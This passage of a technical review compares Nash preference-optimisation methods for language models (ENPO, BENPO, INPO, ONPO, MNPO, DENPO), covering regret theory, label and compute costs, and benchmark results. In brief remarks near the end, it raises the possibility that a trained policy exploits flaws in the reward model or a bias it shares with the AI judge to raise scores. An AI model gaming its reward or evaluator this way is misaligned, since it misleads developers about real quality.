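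A fixed dataset makes the difference clearer. Suppose the data compare only A with B, and show a tie. If each response has a score and the best response is one of those two, the learner can safely choose either. In a preference game without a penalty, an unseen response C might

- tie with A and always beat B, so that "always A" is an equilibrium;
- tie with B and always beat A, so that "always B" is an equilibrium;
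- lose to both, so that any mixture of A and B is an equilibrium.

In every case the data cover an equilibrium policy, but they don't identify it. If the learner's policy puts weights a, b and c on the three responses, its strongest opponent wins with probability ½ + b/2 in the first case, ½ + a/2 in the second and ½ + c/2 in the third. One of the weights must be at least a third, so however many times A is compared with B, the policy's win rate against its strongest opponent is at least 1/6 below the equilibrium's ½ in at least one case.

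Audrey Huang and colleagues established a separation of this kind between rewards and general preferences in their 2025 work on χ²-preference optimisation. Their method's penalty grows with both the ratio π/π_ref and its logarithm, which strongly discourages responses that are rare in the data. For preference games, they combine this penalty with mirror-descent steps. Nan and colleagues describe the resulting sample-size guarantee as the only earlier one based directly on such steps.

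The guarantee requires the dataset to cover the responses of competing opponents. Hosseini and colleagues measure coverage by the average of π(y)/π_ref(y), where a larger average means worse coverage. In Nan and colleagues' example, the average is 72 billion at β = 0.01 for the opponent who always answers A. An offline learner can't improve the coverage, so it has no guarantee of low regret when the reference policy is poor, as Nan and colleagues point out.

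### How ENPO works

Exploratory Nash Preference Optimization (ENPO) keeps two policies, a main policy that follows mirror descent and an explorer that supplies responses the main policy would rarely produce. In round t, the learner takes four steps.

1. It draws t pairs, with one response in each from an earlier main policy, π_{t−2}, and the other from the latest explorer. It adds these pairs to a growing pool. It also draws t separate responses from the current main policy, π_{t−1}.
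2. For every response in the pool, it draws t opponents from π_{t−1} and asks for a comparison with each. The share of wins gives an estimated win rate p̂(y).
3. It fits the next main policy, π_t, to these win rates.
4. It chooses the next explorer.

The fit in step 3 minimises

Σ (h(y, y′) − η[p̂(y) − p̂(y′)])² − α_t Σ log π(ỹ)

The first sum runs over the pairs in the pool, with each past round's batch averaged. Here h is the log-ratio from INPO's loss, with π_{t−1} as the current policy. This loss, like DNO's, contains the win rates explicitly, so the pairs can come from an explorer very different from the current policy.

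The second sum covers the separate responses ỹ drawn from π_{t−1}. It resembles supervised fine-tuning (SFT), except that the model wrote the example answers itself. Averaged over many responses, −log π(ỹ) equals KL(π_{t−1}‖π) plus a constant, so this term keeps the new policy close to the old one. Nan and colleagues call it pessimistic. Where the pool contains little information about a response, the main policy stays as it was. XPO's extra term has the opposite sign and pushes the policy away from familiar responses, which is the explorer's role in ENPO.

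To choose the explorer, the learner looks for a policy π̃, and an alternative π to the new main policy, that together maximise

(average of log(π_t/π) over π_{t−1}'s responses − average of log(π_t/π) over π̃'s responses)² / (λ + squared disagreement between π_t and π on the pool)

where λ is a constant. The ratio is large when π_t and π agree about the pairs in the pool but disagree about the responses π̃ would give. Ye and colleagues choose their enhancer in a similar way, by comparing candidate preference functions. ENPO compares candidate policies instead, so it never has to fit a preference model.

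After the first round of the three-response example, the pool contains only comparisons of B with itself. No alternative policy differs from π_t on those comparisons, so only the numerator matters. The numerator is largest for a policy that almost always answers A, so the next batch compares B with A. The learner therefore finds A without sampling it from π_ref.

### What the theorem guarantees

The theorem makes three main assumptions besides symmetric preferences.

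- The class of permitted policies is finite and contains π_ref and the Nash policy.
- The class also contains the exact mirror-descent update of each of its policies, a condition called realisability. Policies very close to π* are exempt, because exact updates approach π* without reaching it and a finite class couldn't contain them all.
- For every response, the probabilities under any two permitted policies have a log-ratio of at most V/β, where V is a constant.

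With a step size of η = 2β/(1 + 4β²), the regret over T rounds is then, with high probability, at most of order

L √(S T) / β²

L is a logarithmic factor that includes log T and the log of the number of policies. S, which plays the role of the eluder coefficient, measures how long the explorer can keep finding responses about which the pool provides little information. The regret divided by T bounds the shortfall of the best candidate among the main policies and their average.

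The proof bounds how errors build up over rounds, which the regression methods' analysis lacked. The error in each round is how much further a competing policy is, in KL divergence, from the fitted policy than from the exact update. One part of this error concerns the main policy's own responses, and the other comes from moving to the competitor's responses. The SFT-style term controls the first part because the learner evaluates that term on the main policy's responses. For the second part, the competitor can't expose a larger error than the explorer can, relative to what the pool has already tested. Once the explorer has exposed an error, the pool contains the relevant responses, so the regression can correct it. Over T rounds, the sum of these errors therefore grows only like √T, even for a competitor whose responses the main policy never gives.

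Whether S is small depends on the class of policies. Nan and colleagues bound S by a constant times log T times the pair coverage of the class. The pair coverage is the largest factor by which any combination of two permitted policies exceeds a single distribution over response pairs, when that distribution is chosen to make the factor as small as possible. The learner doesn't need to know this distribution, and π_ref can be far from it. With only three responses, the pair coverage is at most 9, because no combination can exceed the uniform distribution over the nine ordered pairs by a larger factor.

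For text, the pair coverage could be enormous. The third assumption alone only bounds it by e^(2V/β), which would reintroduce the exponential factor. But if the policies' log-probabilities are linear in d known features, apart from the normalising constant, a standard argument gives an S that grows with d and log T instead.

ENPO also uses a lot of labels. The pool holds t(t + 1) responses in round t, and the learner compares each of them with t new opponents, which takes about t³ queries. A hundred rounds need about 26 million queries, while INPO would need 5,050 labels if it drew the same number of pairs. ENPO can't reuse old labels because they record wins against a previous policy. A fitted preference model would avoid this, since its estimate of P(y ≻ y′) doesn't depend on the current policy, but ENPO doesn't fit one and so has to repeat comparisons. Nan and colleagues say that they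 did not try to reduce the batch size, and that better sampling might reduce it.

The constants are larger still. For the three-response example at β = 0.01, with δ = 0.1 and S at its minimum of 1, the theorem guarantees an average shortfall of 0.05 only after about 3 × 10¹⁹ rounds, or roughly 10⁷⁷ queries. A learner that waited for π_ref to produce A would need about 72 billion responses on average. ENPO's guaranteed number of queries drops below INPO's exponential lower bound only once β falls to around 0.001. The theorem is evidence about how the difficulty grows as the penalty weakens, but a developer can't use it to plan a training run.

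### Has the difficulty moved?

Nan and colleagues present ENPO as an answer to Lee and colleagues' open problem, which asked for efficient algorithms that use mirror descent. ENPO does remove the Nash oracle. It fits the main policy by solving a regression problem with a likelihood term, which is the kind of training developers already do.

To choose the explorer, the learner must maximise the formula over two policies at once, and the theorem assumes that it finds the exact maximum. A computer could check all 73 billion pairs of the 271,000 policies in the example's class. A language model's parameters allow far too many policies to check. The class of 8-billion-parameter networks with 16 bits per parameter is finite, but the natural logarithm of the number of policies in it is about 89 billion.

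A developer would have to search by gradient steps, estimating the average over π̃ from samples drawn from π̃. In the example, a search that starts near π_ref would almost never sample A, so the samples would not show that moving towards A increases the ratio. This is the original exploration problem again, except that calculating the ratio requires only log-probabilities and no human labels. ENPO has made the difficulty computational rather than statistical, which is useful if human labels are the scarce resource.

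Their practical version, Direct ENPO (DENPO), replaces the search with a shortcut. It sets the alternative policy equal to the previous main policy and replaces the measure of past disagreement with a KL penalty of strength b. The explorer then has an explicit form:

π̃(y) ∝ π_{t−1}(y) · (π_t(y)/π_{t−1}(y))^(1/b)

With b = 1, the explorer is the new main policy, and a smaller b exaggerates the latest change. DENPO trains the explorer with a DPO-style loss that treats whichever of two responses gained more log-probability in the last update as the preferred one, so this step needs no new labels.

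The shortcut explores further in the direction the policy is already moving, but no longer targets gaps in the data. In the three-response example, the main policy hasn't moved, so the explorer is also π_ref and DENPO stalls just as INPO does. The regret theorem doesn't apply to DENPO, and good benchmark scores for DENPO would not be evidence that ENPO's exploration works.

### Logarithmic regret, with the oracle back

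Nan and colleagues' second algorithm, Bonus-Explorer ENPO (BENPO), uses the Nash oracle but has a much better bound. After each label, it fits a preference function by maximum likelihood and calls the oracle on the estimate. It draws one response from the resulting Nash policy, then searches for a second response for which the candidate preference functions disagree most about the comparison, relative to their disagreement on the comparisons already made. The labeller then compares the two responses.

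The sum of the duality gaps over T rounds is at most of order

(eluder coefficient) · log(T|𝒫|/δ) / β

where |𝒫| is the number of candidate preference functions. The appendix states the bound with an extra factor of log T, so (log T)² is the safer description. It contains no exponential in 1/β and doesn't require a bilinear model.

The proof, like Lee and colleagues' bound on the shortfall, uses the penalty to turn an error into a squared error. The Nash policy of an estimate P̂ has a duality gap of at most 4/β times an average squared error. The average is over the policy's responses y, and each y contributes the largest squared error in P̂(y ≻ y′) for any opposing response y′. BENPO searches for that opposing response separately for each prompt, whereas Ye and colleagues choose a single enhancer policy. Nan and colleagues credit the per-prompt search for the sharper result.

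Ye and colleagues' algorithm needed 59 million labels in the earlier worked example. Under the same conditions, the explicit constants in BENPO's proof give an average shortfall of 0.05 after about a million labels at β = 0.1, or 11 million at β = 0.01. But BENPO calls the Nash oracle after every label, while Ye and colleagues' algorithm calls it only 20 times. BENPO must also search all possible texts for the most disputed response, comparing every pair of candidate preference functions as it searches.

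Nan and colleagues say that the bounds of Wu and colleagues and of Lee and colleagues both contain an exponential factor. The factor is explicit in Wu and colleagues' bound. In Lee and colleagues' bound, β appears explicitly only through 1/β, but the bound also contains 1/C_min, where C_min measures how well the exploration policy covers the feature space. If the learner can explore only with π_ref, and each response in the three-response example has its own coordinate, then C_min equals ε and 1/C_min equals e^(1/(4β)). The exponential is absent only if the developer already has a policy that produces the rare responses.

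The table lists what each algorithm still needs. A "preference fit" chooses a preference function by maximum likelihood, and a "policy fit" trains a policy on a loss.

| Algorithm | Oracles it still needs | Dependence on β and T | Coverage assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| INPO | Policy fit | No online guarantee; can stall for about e^(1/(4β)) labels | None stated |
| Main policy with enhancer | Preference fit, Nash oracle, search over policies | Regret of order √T, no exponential factor | None beyond a small eluder coefficient |
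| Greedy sampling with π_ref | Preference fit, Nash oracle | (log T)², times an exponential in 1/β | None beyond the KL penalty |
| Greedy sampling with ρ | Preference fit, Nash oracle | (log T)²/β or √T | ρ covers every direction of feature space |
| Explore-then-commit | Preference fit, one call to the Nash oracle | √(T/β) or T^(2/3) | ρ covers every direction of feature space |
| BENPO | Preference fit, Nash oracle, search over responses | (log T)²/β | None beyond a small eluder coefficient |
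| ENPO | Policy fit, search over pairs of policies | √T/β² | Some distribution covers all pairs of permitted policies |
| XPO, Bradley-Terry only | Policy fit | No exponential factor | Some distribution covers all permitted policies |
| χ² method, offline | Policy fit | No regret bound | The dataset covers competing opponents |

XPO is the only online method in the table that has a guarantee and involves no computation harder than fitting a policy, but it requires a reward. For general preferences, every algorithm with logarithmic regret calls a Nash oracle. Nan and colleagues leave open whether a learner could match that rate with ordinary optimisation alone.

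## What do experiments on language models show?

Experiments on language models test simplified versions of these algorithms. Training lasts three to six rounds, AI models supply the labels, and a short training run on sampled responses replaces each exact update. In these experiments, methods based on the preference game usually score higher on chat benchmarks than methods based on a reward. But the scores do not measure how close a trained model is to the Nash policy, and some of the gains appear even when the training labels cannot contain a cycle.

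Most of the experiments use the same three benchmarks. AlpacaEval 2 has 805 instructions, and an AI judge compares the model's answers with GPT-4 Turbo's. Researchers usually report a length-controlled win rate, which corrects for judges' tendency to prefer longer answers. Arena-Hard also uses an AI judge, which compares the model's answers to 500 difficult user queries with those of an older GPT-4. In MT-Bench, a judge rates answers to 80 two-turn questions from 1 to 10.

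### Early results from 2024

Ye and colleagues trained Zephyr-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, for three rounds, using self-play IPO in place of the Nash oracle. The trained model had a win rate of 17.67% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 9.36% for offline IPO. Offline IPO trains on a fixed dataset and against a fixed opponent, so this comparison can't separate the benefit of fresh responses from the benefit of self-play.

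INPO's original experiments are more informative because their main baseline, iterative DPO, also samples new responses in every round. Both methods started from a fine-tuned version of Llama-3-8B. The researchers ran each method with two sources of labels: a Bradley-Terry reward model, which cannot produce cyclic preferences, and a preference model.

On AlpacaEval 2, the starting model scored 16.0%. With labels from the reward model, iterative DPO reached 28.3% and INPO 37.6%. With labels from the preference model, they reached 28.5% and 42.6%. INPO therefore led by 9.3 points even with the reward model's labels, which contain no cycles. Switching to the preference model raised INPO's score by 5 points and left iterative DPO's almost unchanged. On Arena-Hard, however, the switch raised iterative DPO's score by 5.4 points and INPO's by 3.1, so methods that don't solve a game can also benefit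 from a preference model.

The KL penalty made little difference to INPO's scores over three rounds. INPO scored 42.6% on AlpacaEval 2 and 37.8% on Arena-Hard with the penalty, and 41.6% and 36.5% without it.

### ONPO and multiplayer training

Papers on newer methods usually use INPO as the baseline. The table gives percentage win rates on AlpacaEval 2 and then Arena-Hard. Scores are comparable only within a row, because the judges, starting models and training data differ between rows. Even within a row, the methods can use different amounts of compute.

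| New method and starting model | Source of training labels | Judge | DPO-type baseline | INPO | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ONPO, Mistral-7B | Preference model | GPT-4 Turbo preview | 32.0 / 22.2 (iterative DPO) | 35.3 / 25.3 | 42.8 / 29.7 |
| ONPO, Llama-3-8B | Preference model | GPT-4 Turbo preview | 28.3 / 31.9 (iterative DPO) | 44.2 / 37.0 | 48.6 / 36.4 |
| MNPO, Gemma-2-9B | Reward model | GPT-5-mini | 54.4 / 45.6 (DPO) | 56.1 / 48.0 | 57.3 / 52.3 |
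| DENPO, Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Reward model | GPT-4 Turbo / GPT-4o-mini | 40.8 / 45.3 (XPO) | 45.8 / 50.8 | 47.9 / 55.1 |

Zhang and colleagues tested ONPO, the optimistic method, using eight responses per prompt and INPO's tournament. ONPO clearly beat INPO on Mistral-7B, but on Llama-3-8B it led only on AlpacaEval 2 and MT-Bench. On Mistral-7B, it stayed ahead of the baselines at step sizes between 67 and 200.

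They consider these results consistent with ONPO's better bound on the duality gap, but that bound can hardly explain scores after three or five rounds. After five rounds, the bound of 4D/T is below 1, the largest possible gap, only if D is below 1.25. A uniform policy over just four responses gives a larger D than that. A simpler explanation is that ONPO fits the network twice in each round, while INPO fits it once on the same number of labelled pairs.

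Baseline scores also vary between papers. SPPO, the method that fits estimated win rates, scored 32.8% on AlpacaEval 2 in the INPO paper and 38.5% in the ONPO paper, although both used the same starting model, preference model and judge. That 5.7-point difference is larger than ONPO's 4.4-point lead over INPO on Llama-3-8B.

*Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2025, not the group that analysed greedy sampling) extends the game to several players with a method called MNPO. In the main version, the opponents are earlier versions of the policy being trained. The labels still come from comparing two responses by the current policy, and the earlier versions enter the loss only as reference models. The method regresses the new policy's log-ratios relative to a weighted blend of these models. In this scheme, INPO is already a three-player method because it uses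 both the current policy and π_ref.

"Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization" (MNPO) trained Gemma-2-9B-it for three rounds on eight H100 GPUs, using a dataset of about 60,000 examples. MNPO beat INPO by 1.2 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 4.2 on Arena-Hard. Some of that lead may come from extra tuning, because the paper searched over several weightings of the earlier policies for MNPO but ran INPO with its published settings. Going from two players to three added 2.9 points on AlpacaEval 2, and a fourth player added only 0.15.

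Wu and colleagues also repeated an evaluation with three judges, averaging over three runs. MNPO led INPO by 4.8 points with a GPT-4 Turbo preview as judge, 1.4 with GPT-4.1 and 1.0 with GPT-5-mini. INPO led DPO by 1.0, 3.9 and 2.2 points, respectively. The methods ranked in the same order with all three judges, but MNPO's lead over INPO was the larger gap only with GPT-4 Turbo. With the other two, INPO's lead over DPO was larger.

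A second version of MNPO is meant for labellers who have different preferences. It trains three models together, each with labels from a different reward model. They scored between 56.0% and 59.6% on AlpacaEval 2, 1.8 to 3.9 points more than in two-player versions. The payoffs in this game no longer add up to a constant, so the usual convergence guarantee does not apply. Each extra player also adds a 9-billion-parameter model to train.

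Neither method seems to damage other abilities much. ONPO raised Mistral-7B's average over six academic benchmarks from 54.6 to 55.4, although its score on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, fell from 49.5 to 47.8. MNPO raised Gemma's average over seven benchmarks from 70.3 to 71.1, almost entirely because of one science test, GPQA. Wu and colleagues also emphasise that MNPO is the only method to score above zero on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, where it scored 3.33%, or one problem out of 30.

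### DENPO at equal cost

Nan and colleagues compared DENPO, the practical form of ENPO, with INPO and with XPO, which adds an exploration term to online DPO. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with each method for three rounds, using 20,000 prompts per round, and repeated each run three times.

At INPO's default step size of 133, DENPO scored slightly below INPO on all four measures, which included AlpacaEval 2 scores from two judges. DENPO's advantage appeared only with larger steps. At a step size of 1,067 and a smaller β, DENPO reached 58.3% on AlpacaEval 2 with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, while INPO fell to 30.2%, below the starting model's 34.8%.

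This is good evidence that DENPO is more stable, but weaker evidence that exploration helps. DENPO adds both an explorer and an SFT-style term, so the comparison with INPO can't separate their effects. The two losses also use the step size differently. INPO's target is always η/2, whereas DENPO's shrinks to zero when both responses win equally often, so the same nominal step size can produce much smaller updates in DENPO.

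With each method at its best setting, DENPO scored higher than INPO by 4.6 points on AlpacaEval 2 with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, by 2.1 with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, and by 4.3 on Arena-Hard. With three runs per method, only the first of these differences is significant at the 5% level in a standard t-test.

Equal numbers of rounds don't mean equal costs, which Nan and colleagues measured in detail:

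| Method | Responses per prompt | Preference queries per prompt | Optimiser steps per round | GPU-hours per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XPO | 16 | None (16 reward scores) | 217 | 12.5 |
| INPO | 8 | 10 | 109 | 7.2 |
| DENPO | 8 | 8 | 311 | 15.9 |

The DENPO paper concludes that the method is not substantially more costly than the baselines, but a round of DENPO takes 2.2 times as many GPU-hours as a round of INPO. DENPO uses labels more efficiently. Its average scores after two rounds and 320,000 preference queries were higher than INPO's after three rounds and 600,000. That would be a useful trade if people supplied the labels, since human labels usually cost more than GPU time.

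One INPO run was continued for six rounds to roughly match DENPO's compute. It took 45.9 GPU-hours, compared with 47.9 for three rounds of DENPO. The extra training made INPO worse. On AlpacaEval 2 with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, its score fell from 54.0% at an earlier checkpoint to 45.6% after the sixth round, while DENPO scored 57.9%. DENPO led the earlier checkpoint by 3.8 points on this measure, by 1.2 with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, and by 2.2 on Arena-Hard, and the two tied on MT-Bench. The comparison uses a single INPO run, and the 1.2-point lead is smaller than the variation between DENPO's runs.

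INPO's decline suggests that more rounds don't always bring a policy closer to an equilibrium. Exact mirror descent with a small enough step gets closer to the Nash policy in every round, but INPO's updates are approximate, and their errors may have accumulated. The policy may also have learned to exploit flaws in the reward model that supplied its labels. The benchmark scores are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

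### How much does the equilibrium add to sampling?

The inference-time methods of Hosseini and colleagues can solve a small game exactly, so they should show more clearly what an equilibrium is worth. But a much simpler rule did almost as well as Best-of-Nash. It picks the response with the highest average win rate against the other 63, known as the Borda winner:

| Method | TLDR | HelpSteer2 | UltraFeedback |
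|---|---|---|---|
| Base model alone | 62.9% | 44.1% | 23.9% |
| Borda winner | 72.5% | 67.9% | 45.7% |
| Best-of-Nash | 73.5% | 68.8% | 48.8% |

Hosseini and colleagues found that the Borda winner was also a Condorcet winner in 73.8% of samples, so both rules returned the same response. They argue that this agreement comes from the data and doesn't make the equilibrium redundant. They are right in principle, but the agreement leaves few prompts on which the equilibrium could help. If the same share applies to UltraFeedback, the 3.1-point difference comes from about 26 of the 100 test prompts, too few to show whether the equilibrium helps.

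The same figure implies that at most 26.2% of the samples lacked a Condorcet winner, which gives a rough limit on how much cycles matter here. The true share may be lower because a Condorcet winner need not be the Borda winner. However, these preferences come from a trained model, and human preferences could contain more or fewer cycles.

They also compared a reward model with a preference model, training both from the same 4-billion-parameter network on the same HelpSteer2 pairs. When choosing among 128 responses, the reward model had a win rate of 64% and Best-of-Nash had 68%, compared with 47% for a random choice. If this test used 100 prompts, like the main experiments, the four-point difference could easily be due to chance, and even a real difference might not come from cycles.

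Hosseini and colleagues also compared these methods with fine-tuning. They trained Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, with Nash-MD for one pass through HelpSteer2. Its score rose from 34.2% to 41.5%, while Best-of-Nash reached 50.5% and Nash Mirror Descent 52.0% without any training. Nash-MD raised the share of outright wins only from 13% to 14%. Most of its gain came from turning losses into draws, which are cases where the judge changed its verdict when the two answers swapped places. A single short run is not a strong test of Nash-MD, and the other two methods have to generate and compare 64 responses for every prompt a user sends.

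### Where do the gains come from?

Fresh responses explain part of the improvement over offline training, but they can't explain why INPO beats iterative DPO or XPO, which also generate fresh responses. In experiments by Nan and colleagues, XPO generated twice as many fresh responses as INPO but scored about 5 points lower on AlpacaEval 2 with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. They tested one configuration of XPO and four of INPO, but INPO's default setting was also its best, so this lead did not come from tuning on the benchmarks.

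Cycles can't explain it either, because a reward model supplied the labels in that comparison. The same was true of half of INPO's original experiments and the main version of MNPO. With such labels, maximising the score and seeking the equilibrium should favour the same responses, apart from the effects of the penalty and of noise in the labels.

Training details are a more likely cause. INPO's loss has a definite target, unlike the DPO loss. INPO also anchors each update mainly to the current policy, which lets the model move further from its starting point over several rounds. An experiment could isolate these effects by giving iterative DPO the same moving anchor and training both methods on the same pairs. If the difference then disappeared, INPO would still be a useful training method, but its success would provide little evidence about the value of a Nash equilibrium.

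The size of the advantage also depends on the starting model. In the experiments by Zhang and colleagues, INPO led iterative DPO on AlpacaEval 2 by 15.9 points on Llama-3-8B but only 3.3 on Mistral-7B. On MT-Bench, however, iterative DPO scored slightly higher than INPO on Llama-3-8B, 8.34 against 8.28.

### Why a win rate is not a duality gap

A benchmark measures how often a model beats one fixed opponent, while the duality gap depends on the strongest opponent, so the two can rank policies in opposite orders. In the lopsided cycle, suppose the benchmark's reference always answers B. A policy that always answers A wins 90% of the time, while the Nash policy wins only 50%, because it ties with every response. The benchmark would rank "always A" higher, although an opponent who answers C beats that policy 60% of the time and no opponent beats the Nash policy more than half the time.

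A win rate against one opponent gives only a lower bound on how far a policy is from equilibrium. If some opponent wins with probability q, the duality gap without a penalty is at least 2q − 1. Mistral-7B trained with ONPO had a length-controlled win rate of 42.8% against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2. Taken at face value, this means GPT-4 Turbo won 57.2% of the time, so the gap under that judge's preferences is at least 0.14. The gap could be much larger, because a stronger opponent might win more often.

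A more direct test would freeze the trained model and use reinforcement learning to train a second model to beat it, with the original preference model as the judge. The second model's win rate would give a better lower bound on the gap, which is the quantity the theorems are about. This would take roughly as much compute as another training run.

The choice of judge also matters. Zhang and colleagues list a score of 24.8% on AlpacaEval 2 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with a GPT-4 Turbo preview as the judge. Nan and colleagues report 28.6% for the same model with a later GPT-4 Turbo and 34.8% with GPT-4o-mini. The evaluation settings may differ too, but this 10-point spread for the same model is larger than most of the differences between the newer methods.

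Zhang and colleagues defend AlpacaEval 2 by citing a correlation of 0.98 between its length-controlled rankings and those of Chatbot Arena, where people vote on anonymous answers. This supports using it to detect broad differences between models, but doesn't guarantee that a gain of two or three points from fine-tuning reflects what people prefer. Two benchmarks can also rank the same models in opposite orders, even when the score gaps are large. With GPT-5-mini as the judge, Wu and colleagues found that Gemma-2-9B-it, before any further fine-tuning, beat Llama-3.3-70B on AlpacaEval 2 by 50.2% to 29.4% but lost to it on Arena-Hard by 45.0% to 59.2%.

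AI models supplied both the training labels and the scores in all the comparisons from 2025 and 2026 described here. If the labeller and the judge share a bias, such as favouring a certain format, training can raise the score by exploiting it. Using several judges helps only if their biases differ, and the three that Wu and colleagues used all come from OpenAI.

### Practical use and scale

Developers can try some of these methods with existing code. Hugging Face's TRL, a widely used open-source library for training language models, has offered a Nash-MD trainer, and Wu and colleagues have released the code for MNPO. But an available trainer is weak evidence that developers use the method in large training runs. The models trained in the experiments above have at most 9 billion parameters, and most date from 2024 or earlier. None of the comparisons in this section uses EGPO, the extragradient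 method, as a baseline.

The measured GPU time gives a rough idea of the compute needed to follow the theory more closely. The constant-step bound for exact mirror descent at β = 0.1 was 194 rounds. At INPO's 7.2 GPU-hours per round, that is about 1,400 GPU-hours, or a week on the eight-GPU machine that Nan and colleagues used. But they ran INPO at β = 0.0025, where the same bound is about 450,000 rounds, or more than 3 million GPU-hours.
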